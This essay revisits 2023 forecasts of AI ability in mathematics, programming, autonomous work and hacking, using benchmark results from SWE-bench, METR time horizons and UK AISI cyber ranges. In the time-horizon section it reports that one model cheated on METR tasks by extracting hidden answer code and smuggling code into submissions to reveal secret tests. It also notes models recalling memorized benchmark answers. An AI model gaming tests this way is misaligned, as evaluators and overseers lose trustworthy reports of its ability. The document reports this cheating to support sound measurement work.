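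Mathematicians are divided. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that OpenAI's October theorem about the zeros would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Bloom calls the solutions to the unit distance problem and two other famous Erdős problems a watershed. But more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. An independent advisory group that OpenAI helped set up asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish results but kept testing, arguing that this helps it build better tools for scientists. It has promised to fund workshops on understanding the major proofs that AI produces.

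## Programming

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at coding, and the 2023 evidence came mostly from short puzzles. GPT-4 had beaten a strong human baseline on LeetCode interview-practice problems posted after its training data ended, and had passed mock interviews for several large technology companies. GPT-4 did less well on Codeforces, which runs harder contests, but DeepMind's AlphaCode matched the median competitor there.

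The hardest of these tests was APPS, a set of 10,000 problems from contest and practice websites that Steinhardt had helped create in 2021. AlphaCode solved 7.8% of them and a newer system, Parsel, solved 25.5%. The median forecast on Metaculus was that a system would reach 80% in 2027, a score Steinhardt thought would exceed all but the very best humans.

Developers have since moved to other tests. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), a model launch post from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, compares seven models on four benchmarks, none of which is APPS. Current models would probably score above 80% on APPS, but the problems and many solutions have been public for years, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

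New contests avoid that problem, and models soon caught up with the best human contestants. At the September 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems within the contest's time limit, and the best university team solved 11. People stayed ahead a little longer in contests that have no exact answer, where contestants try to keep improving a score. In July 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won a ten-hour contest of this kind in Tokyo, and OpenAI's model came second. That December an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a shorter one.

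### From puzzles to real projects

A contest problem fits on a page, but most paid programming consists of changing a large body of code that other people wrote. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests this kind of work with problems from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. The benchmark has 2,294 problems from 12 projects, including 850 from the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

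Each problem starts from a bug report or request that a project's programmers have already dealt with. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. The change must then pass every test in two sets that the model can't see. One set checks that the problem is fixed, using tests that the old code fails, and the other checks that nothing else broke, using tests that the old code passes.

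Some of the tests in SWE-bench were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This became the standard measure of AI coding. By the end of 2025 the best score was 80.9%.

OpenAI abandoned the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required a detail missing from the problem description. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it uses any other name. Other tests check for work that the description doesn't include. For example, one description covers a single bug in a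 mathematics library, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

The models' training data also included some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a specific parameter name, which GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes in its reasoning. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

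About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and no flawed ones would score about 84%, so the slow progress in late 2025, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, may have had little to do with ability. Epoch AI doubted that flaws were holding scores down. It put the error rate at 5% to 10% and noted that the many models it had tested had between them solved 87% of the problems, more than any one model had. But a model that has memorized the answer can solve a flawed problem, so the 87% doesn't rule out that flaws were holding scores down. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

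### How a crowd did with newer information

Epoch AI's doubts come from its review of a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
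|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human experts' score) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | no new score | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | no new score | 62% | 82% |

These forecasts were much better than those available to Steinhardt in 2023, when Metaculus forecasters expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2028. The survey participants had an easier task, since they were predicting one year ahead. OpenAI had also just announced o3, so they already knew about reasoning models, which the 2023 forecasters had not foreseen.

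Forecasters missed by the most on Cybench, where they underestimated progress, as Steinhardt had warned. Judging from the few dozen explanations they left, many said only that the test looked hard and did not extend the existing trend. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they expected companies to train specifically for it.

The crowd's revenue forecast was less accurate. It predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. People who had expected fast progress on tests still underestimated customer spending on the models.

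### Would a maintainer merge it?

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it too checks only whether the code works. Project maintainers also reject working code that is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or makes unnecessary changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes Cognition's attempt to test for these problems. More than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and specified what they would require before accepting a change.

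Some of those requirements are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. The rest, such as readability, only affect how high it scores. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The grading software also runs the tests that the model writes on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there would not have caught the bug. Other checks limit which files the model may change and how much it may add. A language model judges style, following the maintainer's instructions.

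One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it everywhere a C++ project prints one. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function correctly, but where a warning ran over several lines, it sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest the old way. This doesn't affect the output now, but if someone later changes where warnings go, only the first line will move, so the maintainer had made this a blocker.

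Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the test harder in October. The reference solutions change 67% more files than before, and more of the requirements are unstated ones that a programmer should infer. For example, if a neighbouring part of the code has the same bug as the part described in a report, the model should fix both. Cognition still calls such work "far from solved".

The table compares GPT-6 Astra with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Cognition used as the basis for its own model.

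| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.9% | 88.3% | 1.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | 68.5% | 5.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 53.3% | 44.2% | 9.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | 17.7% | 25.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 57.9% | 21.5% | 36.4 |

The two models score about the same on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the oldest test, but Astra scores more than twice as high on the newest ones. A benchmark hides differences between models when their scores are near its maximum, so progress measured by Terminal-Bench 2.1 alone would appear to have nearly stopped.

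*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on FrontierCode 2.0 in November with 49.1%. Extra reasoning helped only up to a point, and at the highest reasoning setting the model cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down.

The 49.1% is a score, not the share of changes that maintainers would accept. A change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style, so the share that clears them must be at least 49%. The published tables list only models, so it is hard to say how a person would do. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because reviewers found subtle problems in the accepted change, so some human work would presumably fail too. Cognition has a commercial interest in the ranking, but its own model did badly, dropping from 50.0%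 on the previous version to 23.9%.

### Does it make programmers faster?

In the first half of 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on how AI affects programmers' productivity, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Each programmer listed real tasks of up to about two hours and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then allowed or forbade AI on each task by a simulated coin flip. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

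Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The 246 tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

The result applies to a narrow setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, which left a model less to contribute, and Becker and colleagues say the finding does not carry over to many other kinds of work. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and also held back large open-ended tasks, where AI might have helped more. The gap between how fast the developers felt they were and how fast they actually were is the finding that has held up best.

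METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

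METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also hurt recruitment. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The experiment was failing because programmers had come to depend on AI tools, which is some evidence that the tools had become useful.

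Survey estimates are larger. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's trial, which covered different people, measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, but a smaller share elsewhere. METR's February report says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of the changes on GitHub.

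Such figures are a poor measure of productivity, because a model may write longer code to do the same job. Progress on the finished product is a better measure. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the gain (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

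### Where "superhuman" fits

Steinhardt proposed a precise test for mathematics but none for programming, so whether his forecast has come true depends on what counts as coding.

The strongest evidence that language models have reached the projected superhuman level at programming comes from research software. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, describes FrontierCS 2, a Berkeley benchmark built from 48 computer science papers. Its creators deleted the code for each paper's main contribution and gave an agent five hours, without internet access, to write a better-performing replacement. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the researchers' code on 28 of the 48 papers, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 22. The researchers had the harder job in one respect, because they also had to think of the problem and build the rest of the software. The papers may also have been in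 the models' training data. Even so, few programmers could write better code than specialists in five hours per problem across dozens of subjects.

Reinforcement learning works best on programming tasks with a measurable score, such as contest problems. Models were superhuman at these tasks by 2026, four years ahead of the forecast's date. They are not yet superhuman at maintaining a large project for years. Much of what makes a change good in such a project is unwritten, and some of it matters only when somebody else edits the code later. The leading models still miss a good deal of this.

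## How long models can work without help

How much a model can do on a large project also depends on how long it can work before someone has to step in. Steinhardt's rough guess was that GPT2030 could do several days' worth of human work on its own, which would take it several hours at five times human speed.

Those two figures are consistent only if the days are eight-hour working days. Three such days are 24 hours of thought, or 720,000 tokens, which a model at five times human speed writes in under five hours. The forecast's figure of 1.8 million years is based on 24-hour days, and three of those would take the model more than 14 hours.

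### Three ways to measure a long run

Suppose a model writes a million tokens while finishing a programming job that takes a skilled person eight hours, or one working day. At 54 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra's standard speed, the run takes about five hours. In the forecast's units, a million tokens equal 33 hours of human thought, or four working days. These three measures can change independently. A faster chip shortens only the running time, while a wordier model adds days of "thought" even though the job is no harder.

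Steinhardt's guess combines tokens and clock time but leaves out the difficulty of the job. An employer would most want to know how difficult a job the model can do, since a model can write for days without making progress.

Models have already passed the 2023 projection, measured by tokens and clock time. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models were still improving on hard mathematics at ten million tokens, equivalent to 42 working days of thought. GPT-6 Astra worked alone for 27 hours on Erdős's problem about sums, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run lasted 88 hours.

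### METR's time horizon

METR measures the third quantity, the human length of the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
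3. The model attempts each task six times with tools and without help, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% horizon.

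The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. At 25 minutes the chance is 80%, so (25/137)^b must equal 1/4, which makes b about 0.81. The rest of the curve follows from these two numbers.

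| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

When a model has a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length, its odds usually differ from task to task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with that last group.

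The shape of the curve also shows that length is only part of what makes a task hard. If a model had the same risk of a fatal mistake for every minute a task takes a human, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The measured 80% horizon is only 25 minutes, because some short tasks are hard for the model and some long ones are easy.

METR counts a task as long only if it is hard to split into shorter ones. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. Debugging a complex system can be a single task that lasts for days when each repair exposes the next fault.

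### The trend and the ceiling

When METR introduced the 50% horizon in March 2025, it found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's later fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

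By early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks in the suite, which left few failures to show where their success drops off. People had also been timed on only five of the 31 long tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

| Model | 50% horizon, in hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
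| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 | |

The Opus figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the Sol figures come from METR (2026). Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its usual agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, so the interval for that estimate extends to more than a year of continuous work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates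 robust.

The problem is not confined to Sol. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

In November, METR introduced a suite with much longer tasks, which let it measure longer horizons (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. But the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so the working week is a rougher figure than GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes.

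Even so, time horizons have grown faster than in one informed forecast. In January Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026 and gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, a working week.

### How far to trust the numbers

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If every human time in the suite is double its true value, every model's horizon is doubled too, but the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be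 wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

A steady doubling time also does not necessarily mean steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed the 30-minute horizon some time ago, so this effect cannot explain the fast growth of 2026.

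A 50% success rate is too low for most unattended work, and many readers would rather see a figure for 99%. METR replies that measuring this would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. On GPT-5's curve, for example, the 99% horizon is half a minute. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is reasonable, but similar growth still leaves a large gap between the horizons, and someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight needs to know the current horizon at high reliability.

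The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. They come with complete instructions and a clear way to score the result, and they don't depend on earlier conversations or other people. METR largely agrees. It says its task lengths describe how long a new hire or contractor unfamiliar with the project would take. It also says models do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

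### Long runs on real work

Companies have begun to publish data from their own staff's use of AI, and it implies far shorter horizons than METR's chart does. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated 80% horizons from data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Naam also used the same models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate what METR's chart would imply for them. Those estimates were 33 times higher for OpenAI's model and 41 times higher for Google's, or about nine hours and six hours.

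Part of that gap arises because an employee who knows the project does a job faster than METR's newcomer would, so the same job counts as shorter. Some of the tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If nobody could do 15% of them as written, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would look very short. These effects could plausibly account for a factor of several, but they seem unlikely to explain the full factor of 33. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

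Epoch AI found the same weakness when it tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Models can fall short even when the work is not long. In its November tests, METR had models design new evaluations of AI, which its staff then scored. The staff would have used none of them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The suite has too few tasks of this kind to show how fast models are improving at them.

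Models can work longest without help when the goal stays fixed and they can check their own progress, most clearly in mathematics but also in video games. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Claude Fable finished the similar *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. A player can usually reverse a wrong turn in a game, but an agent that misreads a customer's request on the first day may spend the rest of the week building the wrong thing.

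### From days to months

Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of AI 2027, thought models would pass very quickly through the several-day stage that Steinhardt projected. In a 2023 comment on the essay, he predicted that once a model could run reliably for a day of human-speed thought across many tasks, its skills would generalise to longer ones. It would then progress very rapidly to weeks, months and years, and eventually have no limit. He did not spell out why, but one plausible reason is that planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them are much the same in a month-long job as in a week-long one.

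Another commenter asked why skill at tasks of one length should carry over to tasks of another. The commenter expected people to check in about every three days because the model would lose track of what they currently wanted, even if it could have kept working. Employees could also keep working without seeing their manager, but within a few days their understanding of the project would be out of date. If this is what limits how long models can work alone, a more capable model still has to ask people what they want, because only they have that information.

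Kokotajlo's prediction implies that each doubling of the horizon should come sooner than the last. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 3.6/0.1, or 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within three years. METR fitted a curve that rises to infinity in this way to models released up to March 2025, but exponential growth fitted much better. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against AI 2027's version of the idea, which projected four hours by the end of that year.

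The doubling time has since shortened, from about 210 days historically to 135 in 2025 and around 110 now, as Kokotajlo's argument would suggest. A less dramatic explanation is that developers have rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and spending on it can no longer grow much faster than the total. If growth does slow, the recent burst came from a new use of computing power and is little evidence of how skills generalise.

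On METR's tasks the leading models passed a working day early in 2026 and reached about a working week by November. Growth from 12 hours to 40 takes just over six months at the current rate, so there was no sudden escape once models could handle a day. But Kokotajlo's condition was reliable work across many kinds of task, and a 50% success rate on software tasks does not meet it. His prediction is still open. (He and his colleagues now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, mainly because of evidence on the pace of research, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.)

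The reply to Kokotajlo has held up better so far. It explains why a model can spend 27 hours on a conjecture that can be stated in one sentence and still disappoint its own developer's staff on short jobs. It doesn't explain everything. The models that designed evaluations for METR lacked judgment about what would be useful, though they hadn't worked long enough to lose track of the task. More frequent check-ins would only have let a person supply that judgment.

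The projection of several days could turn out too low or too high for 2030, depending mostly on which tasks one counts. The table extends three of the horizons by three years, to late 2029, at both METR's original doubling time and the recent one. It uses a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year.

| Measure | Late 2026 | Late 2029, doubling every 7 months | Late 2029, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
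| METR's tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 35 weeks | 20 years |
| METR's tasks, 80% success, by Naam's estimate for OpenAI's model | 9 hours | 8 weeks | 4.6 years |
| OpenAI's own work, 80% success | 16 minutes | 9 hours | 7 weeks |

Steinhardt's guess was much too low for clean tasks, and it would be right only if growth nearly stopped. At the slower rate, a model would still fall short of several days on the work that OpenAI's staff actually give it. Even that rate may be too high, because Naam found that OpenAI's own horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

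## Hacking

Hacking suits a model working alone better than most jobs do, because the goal stays fixed and the model can usually tell whether it has gained access. Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at hacking. He supported his forecasts for mathematics and programming with benchmark scores, but for hacking he relied mainly on an argument about what the work involves.

A hacker first finds a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner never intended, such as read private files. The hacker then writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. Both steps consist largely of reading and writing code, so Steinhardt expected models to get better at hacking as they got better at programming. He also expected them to search large bodies of code for vulnerabilities more carefully than people do, and on a much larger scale.

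Hacking also meets most of Steinhardt's conditions for work that GPT2030 could transform. The model could split the job in advance into separate searches, each checking one target for one type of flaw. It is easy to check whether an exploit works, and although this requires interacting with a target, which takes some time, he didn't think it would slow the model down much. The model could practise beforehand on open-source software, and its copies could then attack large numbers of targets at once.

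As evidence from existing systems, Steinhardt originally wrote that people had reportedly used ChatGPT to produce polymorphic malware, which changes its own code to evade antivirus software. He called this an advanced ability. One reader replied that they had written polymorphic malware for a university project. Another pointed out that the linked article only sketched a design for malware that would request code from ChatGPT, and that a human hacker could supply the code in an attack on one person. ChatGPT would presumably help only with attacking many people at once. Steinhardt removed the link.

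### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginners' tasks, and that no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks.

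Each challenge tests a single skill, but an attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. The first, named The Last Ones, simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

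The institute cautioned that this network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no security staff or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, built with the security firm SpecterOps. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Each earlier range had a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many recommended security practices, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute published the results on 1 December.

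| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, with industrial controls | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower, with industrial controls | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
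| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs on Zero Energy because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

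GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models cost roughly $10 an hour to run, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. For comparison, METR paid programmers $150 an hour in its first trial of AI tools. At $168 each, attacks on a thousand networks like this one would cost $168,000, and an attacker with enough computing power could run them all at the same time, which is the kind of parallel attack Steinhardt had in mind.

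The conditions favoured the models, though. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to limit hacking in the public versions, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team may matter most, because defenders would have many chances to notice a 15-hour attack. Twelve successes in 12 attempts also do not show that the model never fails, since a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

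Even so, the range was hard enough that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to go unbeaten for much longer.

### Real software and the pace of improvement

The institute says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level in two ways. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second, but it was a simulation of one company, so it provides little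 evidence for the first.

An outside test of GPT-6 Astra used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for the security company's FrontierCyber challenges:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra clearly improved on its predecessor, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the elite ones, so a perfect record on one simulated network is a poor predictor of how often a model will succeed elsewhere. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels do not match how hard the challenges are for models.

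Progress has been faster than the institute expected. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

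The February figure is close to the 129 days, or just over four months, that METR found for its mostly software-related tasks. Steinhardt's argument gives reason to expect this similarity if hacking improves with programming, although METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, so the two measures overlap a little. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks hacking ability increasingly comes from better programming and greater autonomy rather than from hacking-specific training.

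Steinhardt did not define superhuman hacking, so the forecast has no exact threshold. By late 2026 the leading models could do work that takes a specialist days, at a small fraction of the price. Their results on the elite challenges are the best evidence that their skill still has limits. The tests on networks without defenders don't show how well the models can avoid detection.

### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

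Security researchers give most publicly disclosed vulnerabilities an entry, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to people searching code with AI. Anthropic's programme for finding flaws, Glasswing, accounts for only 442 of them, so the rise comes from many researchers and companies.

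Software makers are also fixing far more flaws. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in the same month.

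VulnCheck finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, but the total number of vulnerabilities has doubled. On these figures, attackers exploited roughly 670 of the flaws from 2025 and about 1,400 of those from 2026. The 2026 number could rise further, because attackers have had less time to exploit recent discoveries.

Google's researchers use a much narrower count, which also rose. They found 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). That is about two-thirds more per month. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, cites a Google figure of almost 100% growth in exploitation.

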